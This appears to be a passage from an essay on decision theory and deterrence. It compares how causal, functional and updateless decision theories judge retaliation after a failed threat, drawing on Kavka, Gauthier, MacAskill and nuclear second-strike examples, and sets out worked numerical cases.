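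A harder puzzle came up in the same discussions. Suppose B is certain that A predicts her perfectly and never cheats anyone who would punish him. If he cheats her anyway, something has happened that her beliefs rule out as logically impossible, and even UDT's proponents were not sure that UDT would handle this case correctly. One of them replied that B should assign some probability to A cheating a punisher. She then expects to punish occasionally, and the policy can still be worth having. In the deterrence game, this means that a *q*R of 10%, or even 0.1%, is easier to reason about than one of exactly zero.

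The proponents did not think they had solved the problem. A could reason as B does and decide to cheat no matter what he predicts B will do, expecting her to foresee this and see no point in punishing him.

### Attackers who don't respond, accidents and milder responses

If no attacker predicts the defender's response or cares about it, *q*R equals *q*N and retaliating only adds 20 to her loss from each attack. FDT and UDT then agree with CDT that she should not retaliate. But this takes a lot of indifferent attackers. Suppose *q*N is 50%, and four in five would-be attackers ignore her policy while the fifth is always deterred by the prospect of retaliation. Then *q*R is 40%, and her average loss is still slightly lower if she retaliates, at 48 rather than 50. In the blackmail case, by contrast, one indiscriminate blackmailer in 500 was enough to make her pay.

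She can do better if she can recognise the indifferent attackers by something other than the attack. A soldier might be carrying out an order that his superiors issued before they knew whom he would be fighting. If only soldiers in that position carry such orders, she can let their attacks pass without encouraging anyone else. If others can forge the orders, the exemption will attract forgers and her policy should take them into account. (Some attackers may ignore her because they regard her deterrent as itself a threat that one ought not to give in to, which raises the separate question of what counts as a threat.)

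The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose there is an additional 5% chance that a patrol will stray across the border and open fire by mistake, doing the usual 100 of damage. If the defender can't tell accidents from deliberate attacks, her expected loss is 15% × 120 = 18 if she retaliates against everything and 55% × 100 = 55 if she never retaliates, so she should still retaliate. If she can tell them apart, she should retaliate only against deliberate attacks, which lowers her expected loss to 17. This assumes that her policy doesn't affect the number of accidents. If patrols take less care when they expect forgiveness, some retaliation for carelessness may be worthwhile.

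Even a defender who faces only good predictors should not retaliate more than she needs to. The inequality compares full retaliation with none, but she may have many possible responses. For each one, she should add its cost to the 100 she loses in an attack, multiply the sum by the chance of an attack under that policy, and pick the response with the lowest result. If a milder response costs her 5 and attackers still strike 10% of the time, her expected loss is 10.5 instead of 12. The milder response is better as long as the attack rate under it stays below 11.4%.

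She might also retaliate only some of the time. Suppose an attacker who heeds her policy gains 10 from an unanswered attack and loses 30 from an answered one. He will stay away if he expects her to retaliate more than a quarter of the time. A policy of retaliating 30% of the time therefore deters him as well as certain retaliation would, and does her less harm when she faces attackers she can't deter. But he has to predict her odds of retaliating, which is probably harder than predicting that she always will.

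### The beliefs from which the policy is judged

Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before her observations, but the theory doesn't specify how long before. If the defender's starting beliefs already include the attack, *q*N and *q*R are both 1, so she loses 120 if she retaliates and 100 if she lets the attack pass. UDT then recommends letting it pass.

Suppose a defender who has always followed CDT is attacked on Monday. On Tuesday she decides to become updateless because agents who retaliate are safer. Under CDT, this change is worthwhile because future attackers may study the agent she becomes. It could not have influenced Monday's attacker, who had already attacked. She should therefore judge policies by her beliefs on Tuesday, which include Monday's attack. She does not retaliate for that attack, but she does retaliate if another comes on Wednesday.

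The same advice appears in a more general form in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an online essay defending a version of EDT that updates. An agent who has reason to become updateless should do so with respect to the prior she has at the time of the change. That reasoning does not require her to discard what she had already learned.

The convert might have a neighbour who became updateless on Sunday and suffered an identical attack on Monday. On Tuesday the two have the same values, know the same facts and accept the same theory, but the neighbour retaliates for Monday's attack and the convert does not, simply because they adopted the theory on different days. This will be hard to accept for someone who thinks that rational action should depend only on one's present values and evidence. A defender of UDT can reply that the date matters because only the neighbour's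 policy was in force when the attacker made his forecast.

That reply justifies starting from beliefs that predate the forecast, but it doesn't say which ones. The convert might try to go back further, to her childhood beliefs or to some ideal prior that contains no evidence. Whether she retaliated would then depend on how likely those beliefs made it that attackers heed a defender's policy. She would retaliate if they implied a *q*R of 10%, but not if they implied 45%, because her expected loss would then be 54 with a policy of retaliating and 50 without one.

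Evidence can still affect her response. Her policy could be to retaliate unless the records show that attackers here ignore the threat of retaliation, and given such records this may well be the better policy. But UDT still scores policies by the starting probabilities, as in counterfactual mugging. If those probabilities were badly wrong, she can learn this and still be bound by them, unless her policy already allowed for the discovery.

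FDT has the same dependence. Its formula takes the agent's probabilities *P* and her observation *x* as separate inputs, and someone has to decide which of the things she knows go into *P*. She treats the attack as settled if it is part of *P*, whereas if it is part of *x*, she also takes into account the cases where no attack came. Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on what one has observed is usually the best policy, so the choice makes no difference in most decisions, but in the deterrence game it determines whether she retaliates.

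### False alarms

All of this assumes that the defender knows an attack when she sees one. Suppose instead that she responds to an alarm, which always sounds when there is an attack and sometimes when there isn't. If she retaliates against someone who has done nothing, she pays the usual 20 and also starts a war that costs her 1,000. Write *f* for the chance of an alarm when nobody has attacked. With *q*R at 10%, her expected loss from a policy of retaliating is

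10% × 120 + 90% × *f* × 1,020.

| False alarm rate | Expected loss, retaliating | Expected loss, never retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 50 |
| 1% | 21 | 50 |
| 4.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 58 | 50 |

A false alarm rate of 1% nearly doubles the expected loss from the policy, and a rate of 5% makes the policy worse than never retaliating. The effect is large because false alarms happen when nobody is attacking the retaliator, which is most of the time.

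Better deterrence makes each alarm less likely to be genuine. With a 1% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of attack, about 92% of alarms are genuine. If her policy deterred so well that only one retaliator in 1,000 was attacked, ten alarms in eleven would be false. Yet she would lose only about 10 on average by retaliating at every alarm, compared with 50 by never retaliating. If those were her only two options, FDT and UDT would recommend retaliating at every alarm, even though the person she struck had probably done nothing.

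That is a good reason to look for a third option, and usually there is one. She can wait for confirmation. Suppose waiting cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% but makes her fail to answer one real attack in ten, and attackers notice and strike 12% of the time instead of 10%. Her expected loss still falls from 58 to about 15, because she avoids nearly all of the mistaken wars.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) treats an alliance's vote on whether to strike back as an imperfect test, like those that engineers and doctors use. A voting rule that makes retaliation more likely after a real attack makes the deterrent more credible, but it also increases the risk of escalating when there was no attack. In the paper's model of a four-member coalition that retaliates when at least two members vote for it, the chance of retaliating after a real attack averages about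 92%, excluding one scenario in which the members vote almost at random. Because the would-be attacker responds to the rule as a whole, an FDT agent choosing such a rule should weigh both kinds of error before she considers how to respond to any particular alarm.

### A nuclear second strike

A second strike is a state's launch of its surviving nuclear weapons after an enemy's nuclear attack. It resembles the last move of the deterrence game. The attack has already destroyed the state's cities, and launching would kill millions more people without bringing anyone back. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), David Lewis describes the paradox that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate, if that is the best way to prevent an attack, but wrong to carry it out. David Gauthier concluded that carrying it out is also right. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss nuclear weapons, so any FDT verdict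 on a second strike has to be inferred from their rule.

To apply the inequality to nuclear war, let the loss of one's own country be 100, and suppose that a leader who cares about foreign civilians, or about fallout and famine at home, counts the retaliation as a further loss of 100. A policy of retaliating is then better only if it prevents more than half of the attacks that would otherwise come. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual chance of a nuclear attack is 1% for a state that would never retaliate and 0.1% for one that would. The expected annual loss is 1 for the first state and 0.2 for the second, so the policy of retaliating is much better.

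The state might also launch at a false alarm and the enemy launch in return, for a total loss of 200. The advantage of 0.8 disappears once the chance of this reaches 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years. Deterrence that prevents nine attacks in ten can therefore still do more harm than good if the warning system is slightly unreliable.

History doesn't show that the risk is below that level. In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he didn't fully trust the system and expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Weiner (2023) observes that accounts of such episodes tend to suggest that deterrence "fails safe" because people stay calm and technical safeguards work. The world may instead have been lucky. Even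 if the risk of accidental nuclear war had been 0.4% every year, there would have been a 74% chance of getting through 75 years without one. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 47%.

Relying on officers' hesitation as a safeguard also weakens the deterrent, because an enemy who can predict that they will doubt a false alarm may predict that they will doubt a real one. Hesitation therefore lowers *f* and may raise *q*R, so a policy has to be judged on both effects.

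FDT's recommendation also depends on how the enemy makes his forecast. He can study a state's published doctrine and count its submarines, but he may have little idea of what a particular leader would do in a bunker after her country had been destroyed. If his forecast rests only on the doctrine and the submarines, it would have been the same whether her decision function output "launch" or "don't launch". FDT then recommends against launching, for the same reason as CDT. It recommends launching only if the enemy's forecast tracks her decision closely enough to satisfy the inequality. Publishing a fierce doctrine may be worthwhile in both cases, so the usefulness of a deterrent doesn't determine whether FDT recommends launching after it has failed.

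A machine can make the link to the forecast more reliable. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) uses the Soviet "Dead Hand" system as an example of a device that makes a commitment credible. If its sensors had detected a nuclear strike on Soviet territory, it would have answered with an all-out launch against America. The threat was credible, although carrying it out would have done both sides great harm, because no leader had to choose to retaliate at the time. An enemy who knows about such a machine can forecast its response without knowing what anyone is thinking. But the machine also removes the person who might have recognised a false alarm, so its value depends even more on *f*.

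Waiting for proof of an attack avoids part of this difficulty, provided that enough weapons can survive a first strike. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, recommends that the United States adopt a "decide-under-attack" posture, basing the decision to retaliate on evidence of an attack instead of rushing it amid uncertainty. It traces the existing posture to the 1970s, when American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack on vulnerable missiles and command posts would leave them unable to respond. FDT and UDT favour waiting if it reduces mistaken launches without making an attack much more tempting. Suppose, in the illustrative case, that launching on warning carries a 0.3% annual risk of accidental war, while waiting eliminates that risk but doubles the chance of a real attack to 0.2%. The expected annual loss is then about 0.8 from launching on warning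 and 0.4 from waiting.

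## Does a good policy of revenge make the act of revenge rational?

According to FDT and UDT, it is rational for the defender to retaliate after an attack because a policy of retaliating was best for her. Followers of CDT can agree that the policy was best, since it cuts her expected loss from 50 to 12 in the main example from the deterrence game. But they deny that the act is rational, because after an attack, retaliating only adds 20 to her loss.

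Philosophers were arguing about this step decades before FDT, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sorted some of them by how they related the question of whether to make a threat to the question of whether to carry it out. Gregory Kavka and David Lewis thought the two questions were logically independent. David Gauthier and Dworkin himself held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. FDT and UDT support Gauthier's view, at least as he held it in the 1980s.

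### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to answer one, because its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage. The intention would very likely work. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people. He draws three conclusions about anyone in this position:

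- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention.
- It can be right for such a person to corrupt herself so that she becomes able to form it.

The first conclusion contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had used that principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens. He therefore thinks one has to count these effects when judging the intention.

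The second conclusion depends on what an intention is. A good person could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as *trying* to form the intention. To succeed, she would have to be disposed to act against reasons she regards as conclusive, and then she would no longer be both rational and good. A vengeful person, who wants to punish the attacker however much it harms others, would not have this problem.

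Schelling noted that a threatener can hand the decision to someone who wants to carry out the threat. Kavka adds that this person could be the threatener's own future self. A good person might try to re-educate herself to have values that would let her retaliate. In doing so, she would knowingly risk committing a deliberate killing later, which Kavka distinguishes from risking an accident by driving a patient to hospital too fast. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong for someone who is already vengeful to reform.

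Kavka traces all this to an intention being part of two acts. It completes the act of deciding and begins the act of carrying out the decision. Usually both acts are sensible or neither is, but a deterrent intention can be well worth forming even when acting on it would be terrible.

Kavka's paradoxes are about morality, whereas the defender in the deterrence game loses only her own 20 by retaliating. Lewis argued in *Devil's Bargains* that the moral paradox and the paradox about rationality coincide when one's ends are good and the stakes are high enough that pursuing those ends irrationally would be wrong. He sided with Kavka against Gauthier, although he admired Gauthier's paper and thought most of it right. On their view, the defender may have every reason to want the intention to retaliate but no reason to carry it out.

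### The toxin puzzle

In a puzzle Kavka published in 1983, a wealthy scholar will deposit $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he then believes that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at reading intentions, so you have little hope of fooling him. Whether you actually drink the toxin will not affect the money. The puzzle involves no enemy and no moral question.

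Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink the toxin. By morning the money is either in your account or not, and drinking would only make you ill for a day. But if you can see this tonight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you don't get the money.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies that you should drink, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". He argues that if it were the only way to convince the scholar, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin at eight. Simply making up your mind to drink would achieve the same result without the bad night. Someone on Kavka's side can agree that making up your mind is rational and still deny that drinking is. Gauthier objects that such a person has to get around her own rationality to get the million.

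An FDT agent would also drink, provided the scholar's belief depends on what the agent's decision function outputs for the morning. In this puzzle, the person who has to drink has already received her million, whereas a defender who has to retaliate has already suffered the attack. Gauthier came to think this difference was crucial.

### Gauthier in 1984 and in 1994

Gauthier defended deterrence in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. As he later described his view, it is rational for someone to carry out a failed threat if making it was rational given what she knew then, and if she had allowed for the situation she now faces. The defender had allowed for a one-in-ten chance that her threat would fail, so she should retaliate if it does.

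UDT reaches the same verdict as Gauthier, but its reasoning is slightly different. Gauthier's defender relies on an intention she actually formed, whereas an updateless defender need only ask which policy would have looked best. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never mentioned how closely FDT resembles Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement*.

By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of this view. *Assure and Threaten* begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. You will help me with my harvest only if you believe that I will help with yours. But I am about to sell my farm and move to Florida, so I have nothing to gain by helping you in return. If I always do whatever is best for me from the moment of choice onward, I can't honestly assure you of my help, and we both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that I should keep my word. His test is whether keeping a commitment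 leaves me better off than if I had never made it. Helping you passes, because I am still better off than if I had harvested alone.

A threat normally fails the same test. Suppose we share the upkeep of a lane that we both need, and I threaten to let it decay if you stop contributing. If you stop anyway, I would rather maintain it alone than lose it. Carrying out the threat would leave me worse off than if I had never made it, because I would have no lane instead of one I maintain alone. So carrying it out is irrational, and if I know that in advance, I can't sincerely make the threat.

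The two cases differ in what the agent learns before she has to act. She has to keep an assurance only after it has worked, because the other party has already helped, whereas she has to carry out a threat only after it has failed. In 1984 Gauthier thought a rational agent could disregard this information if she had allowed for it. He later thought that someone who carries out a failed threat disregards what she has just learned, which is that threatening was a mistake. On this view, the driver in Parfit's desert should be paid his $1,000, but the defender should let a single attack pass. Timeless decision theory has trouble at the same point for a similar reason.

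Gauthier's 1994 test also rejects assurances that turn out badly. In one of his examples, helping each other is worth 8 to me with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, and harvesting separately is worth 5. An unconditional assurance is worth 6.4 on average, so I would like to give one. But in the unlucky fifth of cases, keeping it would leave me with 0 instead of 5, so by the test I should break it. You would refuse an offer of help that held only if I was lucky, so we harvest separately. The test therefore separates commitments that have turned out well from those that haven't, and most threats whose conditions are met are in the second group.

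Gauthier made an exception for some threats that are part of a policy. A firm might have a policy of punishing every competitor that undercuts its prices. Punishing a particular competitor may cost more than it gains, even counting the benefit to the firm's reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. On Gauthier's test, it should then carry out the punishment.

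Suppose the defender in the deterrence game faces ten would-be attackers in turn. If she had no policy of retaliating, half of them would attack, for an expected loss of 500. She adopts the policy, and only the tenth attacks. Retaliating brings her total loss to 120, far less than the 500 she could expect to lose without the policy, so Gauthier's test allows her to retaliate even though there are no future attackers to deter.

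Now suppose that retaliating would lose her 1,000 instead of 20, and that only 1% of would-be attackers would risk attacking her. In advance the policy still looks excellent, because her expected loss over the ten encounters is 110. But if the tenth would-be attacker does attack, retaliating would bring her total loss to 1,100, which is more than she would have lost without the policy. Gauthier calls threats of this kind apocalyptic and concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make them.

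If each commitment looked best in advance, and the other party's forecast depends on what the agent would do, the theories compare as follows:

| Should she go through with it? | CDT | Gauthier, 1984 | Gauthier, 1994 | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver who saved her | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retaliating after a single threat fails | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retaliating under a policy that has paid off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
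| Retaliating at ruinous cost | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Gauthier admits that, on his later position, an agent who can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat may suffer a disaster that the threat would have prevented. He considered returning to his earlier theory for this reason but decided against it, because an agent who follows that theory continues on a course that she can see is leading to disaster.

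Gauthier's test also depends on what the defender counts as one policy. If she faces only one attacker in her life, the test forbids her to retaliate, but after nine encounters without an attack it permits the same act, even though retaliating would be just as bad for her. She might even count her promise to the driver and her threat to the attacker as parts of a single policy of doing what she says. Because that policy saved her life in the desert, she could then justify almost any retaliation. Gauthier acknowledges that his account needs refining, but he does not say how broadly to define a policy.

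### Can it be rational to make oneself irrational?

Another response is that it can be rational to adopt a disposition even when acting on it is irrational. Gauthier attributes this view to an objector who, he says, might be Derek Parfit, though he doesn't examine how closely Parfit's own arguments match it. According to the objector, it is irrational for me to help with your harvest after you have helped with mine. But my life will go better if I can convince myself that helping is rational, because I can then sincerely assure you that I will help. So it is rational for me to acquire this false belief, even though it will lead me to act irrationally when the time comes.

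The objector argues that a useful way of making decisions might still lead to irrational acts, just as a useful belief can be false. A belief's truth doesn't depend on whether it helps the believer. Gauthier replies that acts have no independent standard corresponding to truth. In his view, a way of deciding is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to, and an act is rational if a rational way of deciding leads to it. He concedes that the objector's position is consistent, but rejects it because it makes rationality defeat its own purpose when an available theory avoids this.

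On the objector's view, the defender should try to become vengeful before anyone attacks. If she succeeds and is then attacked, she will retaliate, sincerely but wrongly believing that it is rational. If she fails and is attacked, she should not retaliate.

### MacAskill's bomb

Most academic decision theorists still accept something like the objector's view. Schwarz calls it standard lore that people would sometimes be better off irrational. The philosopher William MacAskill defends judging an act separately from the disposition behind it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case he calls Bomb.

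You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did or make another prediction about you.

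Under FDT, you should take Left. If your decision function output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and you would have saved $100. In advance, this is plainly the better policy. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the risk of taking Left would cost a trillionth of a dollar on average. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks that taking Left anyway is a far stranger recommendation than any that follows from CDT or EDT.

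MacAskill turns the case into a principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. FDT violates this principle in Bomb and in the deterrence game, where the defender knows that retaliating will leave her worse off.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied that Bomb's description makes the outcome almost impossible for someone who takes Left. He compared complaining about it to losing a bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, then calling the bet irrational. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to face it, and that a policy should be judged by how it does across all the outcomes of that process. By this standard, UDT obtains the most utility because it picks the policy with the highest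 expected value under the agent's prior probabilities.

MacAskill objected that this standard would have someone choose an avocado sandwich because she used to expect to like it, even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy according to her prior is to pick whichever turns out to taste better. That answer seems right, but it helps only when the choice in one situation has no effect on the others, which isn't the case in Bomb or the deterrence game.

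The gambling comparison works less well for the defender. In the main example, one retaliator in ten faces her bad outcome, so it is hardly a freak event. More importantly, the gambler has already lost his stake, whereas she still has the 20 that she would lose by retaliating. She is more like someone who bet on credit, lost, and could leave town without paying. The fact that the bet was good doesn't show that this person has a reason to pay, unless one already accepts that a good policy makes the act it requires rational.

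### The best agent and the best act

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have changed the question. CDT and EDT are accounts of what makes an act right. On his reading of the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would bring its user the most utility over a lifetime, and then judge acts by whether they conform to that procedure. He compares this to confusing the rules of chess with advice on how to play. The rules define winning as checkmate, and maxims such as not bringing the queen out too early help a player achieve it.

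MacAskill proposes using CDT to assess acts, characters and rules separately, each by what it causes. He calls this view Global CDT. It implies that the defender's retaliation is the wrong act, even though a disposition to retaliate may be the right one to have. He dislikes calling this "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational; a rational disposition leads to an irrational act.

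This description fits a defender with a hot temper, who strikes back before she has thought about it. Her temper protects her, although she makes a mistake each time she loses it. The description fits less well if she acts on her own judgement and agrees with MacAskill that retaliating would be a mistake, because an attacker who knows her well will know that she believes this. Kavka's second paradox also applies, because she can't easily keep a disposition to do what she is convinced would be a mistake. MacAskill could accept this. He points out that learning that utilitarianism is true may lead people to do less good, and he does not think this would make it false. Gauthier would reply that a theory of how to pursue one's aims has failed if believing it gets in the way of achieving them.

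Global CDT also recommends only dispositions that *cause* good results. If the attacker relies on old information about the defender, as in retro-blackmail, a retaliatory disposition therefore has no benefit according to global CDT, but FDT may still recommend that the defender retaliate.

### Who ends up with more?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by appealing to its results. They ask which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow, and answer FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. They argue that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children.

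MacAskill responds that the answer depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed something else. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique from 2026, gives a similar example of a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is correct. One commenter objected that you can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory, so such worlds count against none of them. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the point by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

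Excluding the torturers seems reasonable, but it is hard to say which other problems to exclude. Schwarz notes that a follower of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He finds a reading of "fair" on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to the theory. MacAskill adds that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't define the class of fair problems exactly.

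In Schwarz's case Procreation, following FDT also seems to make people worse off, even though nobody is trying to punish them. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has the child and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his place declines and is happy. A reader objected that if every ancestor reasons this way with certainty, the story contains an infinite regress and nobody could be in the man's situation. Schwarz answered that he had meant the connection with the father to be only probable.

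For the defender, the answer depends on whose results one averages. In the earlier example of 200 defenders, attackers strike 50 of the 100 who never retaliate and 10 of the 100 who always do.

| Policy | Average loss, all defenders | Average loss, attacked defenders only |
|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate | 50 | 100 |
| Always retaliate | 12 | 120 |

Yudkowsky and Soares would judge by the middle column. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose, which favours the right-hand column. He concedes that he can't prove his test is better. A defender of FDT can fairly object that the right-hand column leaves out most of the benefit of retaliating, because 40 of the 50 victims in the top row would have been left alone if they had been retaliators. A critic can answer that the woman deciding whether to retaliate already knows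 she is in the right-hand column. Both are correct, so comparing results can't decide between the theories until we settle which defenders to count.

If the attacker were a perfect predictor, no retaliator would appear in the right-hand column. Some defenders of FDT therefore dismiss the critics' cases as logically impossible. Schwarz replied to one such defender that he had fallible predictors in mind, and real attackers are fallible.

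### Could the defender be inside the attacker's forecast?

One reply to the critic is that the victim doesn't know whether she has really been attacked. A predictor who wants to know how she would respond to an attack may simulate her just after one. If the simulation is good enough, it will seem just as real to the simulated victim. A LessWrong commenter made this argument against Schwarz, saying that the person facing the blackmailer might be a hypothetical version of the victim, whose choice determines whether the real victim gets blackmailed.

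Suppose the attacker will stay away if the simulated defender retaliates. If the defender is the simulated one, retaliating saves the real defender 100. If she is the real one, she loses 20 by retaliating. She should then retaliate if she thinks her chance of being in the simulation is greater than one in six, since the expected gain and loss are equal at that probability (1/6 × 100 = 5/6 × 20).

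This argument makes retaliation look much less strange, and it needs neither FDT nor UDT. If the defender is in the simulation, her choice *causes* the attacker to stay away, so a CDT defender who also suspected she was simulated would retaliate too. But the argument requires her to care about the real defender's losses as if they were her own. A commenter on MacAskill's critique noticed that a selfish person in Bomb could reason that if she is simulated, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, and if she is real, taking Left will burn her, so she should take Right. UDT rules this reasoning out because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any person in them as "me". Another commenter pointed out that even the selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before looking. The first commenter replied that the selfish person hadn't done so, and did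 not see how to show that she was wrong to take Right.

Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Most victims of an attack can say the same, because most attackers don't simulate anyone. They predict the victim's response from a reputation, a published doctrine or a stereotype, none of which contains a person who could wonder whether she is real.

Such forecasts raise a problem for FDT even without the simulation argument. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT ignores this correlation and recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. Demski suggested that the agent's choice might still be linked to the forecast, because whatever leads to her decision may also influence some of her compatriots.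 If a different output from her decision function meant that a tenth of them also chose differently, the forecast might shift slightly. A slight shift is not enough in the deterrence game, since retaliating has to prevent more than one attack in six.

MacAskill also thinks FDT makes too much depend on where mere correlation ends and prediction begins. One could turn a simple physical process into a predictor by tiny steps, and at some step FDT's recommendation would suddenly change. Demski replied that every theory of this kind has such switching points, since a tiny change in the odds can make one act slightly better than another. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees, but not if two processes either run the same algorithm or don't.

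Whether two systems compute the same function may not have a definite answer. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly where ours does not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function if it means the opposite, and nothing in the machinery determines which meaning is correct. Demski accepted that this is a big challenge for FDT, though he thinks any account of which physical systems are conscious will need to solve the same problem.

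### Commitment without a claim about rationality

*Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026), a more recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes the critics' point and suggests that FDT's supporters stop calling their subject decision theory. It argues that, since everyone agrees precommitting can be beneficial, one should make a single "great commitment", as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Commitment theory would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational.

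The essay rewrites Bomb so that the safe box sprays glitter over the living room. The narrator sees the bomb, weeps and reaches for the glitter, but can't take it because that would betray his past self. The essay claims that this theory recommends the same acts as FDT without having to call them rational. It says that whether a real person could keep such a commitment when it meant dying is an empirical question. The essay does not ultimately prefer this framing, and says that anyone who wants to show that taking the bomb is *correct* will probably have to face questions about changing the past and about other possible realities.

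Paul Christiano, whom the essay quotes, suspects that much of the dispute is over what words like "right" mean. He is partly right, because Kavka, MacAskill and the commitment theorist could all describe the defender's retaliation as an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. But they would still give her different advice after the attack. Under MacAskill's theory, the right act is to let the attack pass, while the commitment theorist would have her retaliate.

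The commitment theorist's reply to her depends on how firmly the commitment binds. If it has left her unable to do anything but retaliate, she is like Schelling's trapped troops and has no choice to assess. If she can still break it, she needs a reason to keep it, since retaliating now loses her 20 and gains her nothing. The essay's answer is that she owes loyalty to her past self. If she cares more about that loyalty than about the 20, she prefers to retaliate, and CDT would recommend it too. If she doesn't, the essay explains how she might come to retaliate but gives her no reason to do so.

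A commitment of this kind is also made at a particular time. The essay argues that the timing hardly matters in practice, because almost nobody was studied by a predictor before making the great commitment closely enough for it to tell how they would later behave. That may be true of perfect predictors, but an attacker who relies on a rough impression may have formed it years ago, before the defender had committed to anything.

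## Is vengefulness a value or a way of deciding?

FDT and UDT are rules for choosing that take an agent's utility function as given, so they neither add nor remove a taste for revenge. The defender in the deterrence game has no such taste. Retaliating lowers her utility by 20, and that figure can include a dislike of hurting people. If she follows FDT, she retaliates anyway, because a policy of retaliating cuts her expected loss from 50 to 12.

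Most people who hit back would say they did it because they wanted to. An agent who wants revenge can retaliate under CDT, without any new decision theory. So retaliation might come from an agent's values rather than her way of deciding.

### Three defenders who retaliate

Suppose that revenge is worth 30 to a defender who follows CDT. After an attack, she compares −100 for letting it pass with −120 + 30 = −90 for retaliating, so she retaliates. Any value above 20 has this effect. An attacker who knows how much she values revenge can predict this and stay away, and she then gets 0 without having made a commitment. But if revenge were worth more than 120 to her, she would rather be attacked and retaliate than be left in peace, so she would have a reason to provoke an attack.

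Another CDT defender has no wish for revenge, but she earlier switched on a machine that retaliates automatically. The machine was worth having because attackers who know about it tend to stay away. After an attack, she would like to switch it off but can't.

The FDT defender dislikes retaliating, but she does it because the attacker's forecast depends on the output of her decision function. She has no desire for revenge and no machine that commits her to it.

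An attacker who weighs the likely response has the same reason to fear all three defenders, and if he attacks anyway, all three strike back. But they feel differently about retaliating. If the attacker died of a heart attack before anyone could respond, the vengeful defender would be sorry, because revenge would have left her 10 better off. The other two would be relieved to save 20. The defender with the machine would also pay an engineer 10 to disable it after the attack, since −110 is better than −120. The FDT defender could call off her retaliation without paying anyone, but she still retaliates.

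### Cases that tell them apart

Suppose a fanatic attacks no matter what response he expects, and the defender can tell this from his history. A policy of retaliating against recognisable fanatics prevents no attacks, so an FDT defender does not retaliate. The vengeful defender still does, because she prefers −90 to −100 even when nothing could have stopped the attack. If she wants to punish only people who deserve it, she might spare a conscript who was following orders, but she would still punish the fanatic, because he chose to attack. The machine also retaliates, unless its builder made an exception for such attackers.

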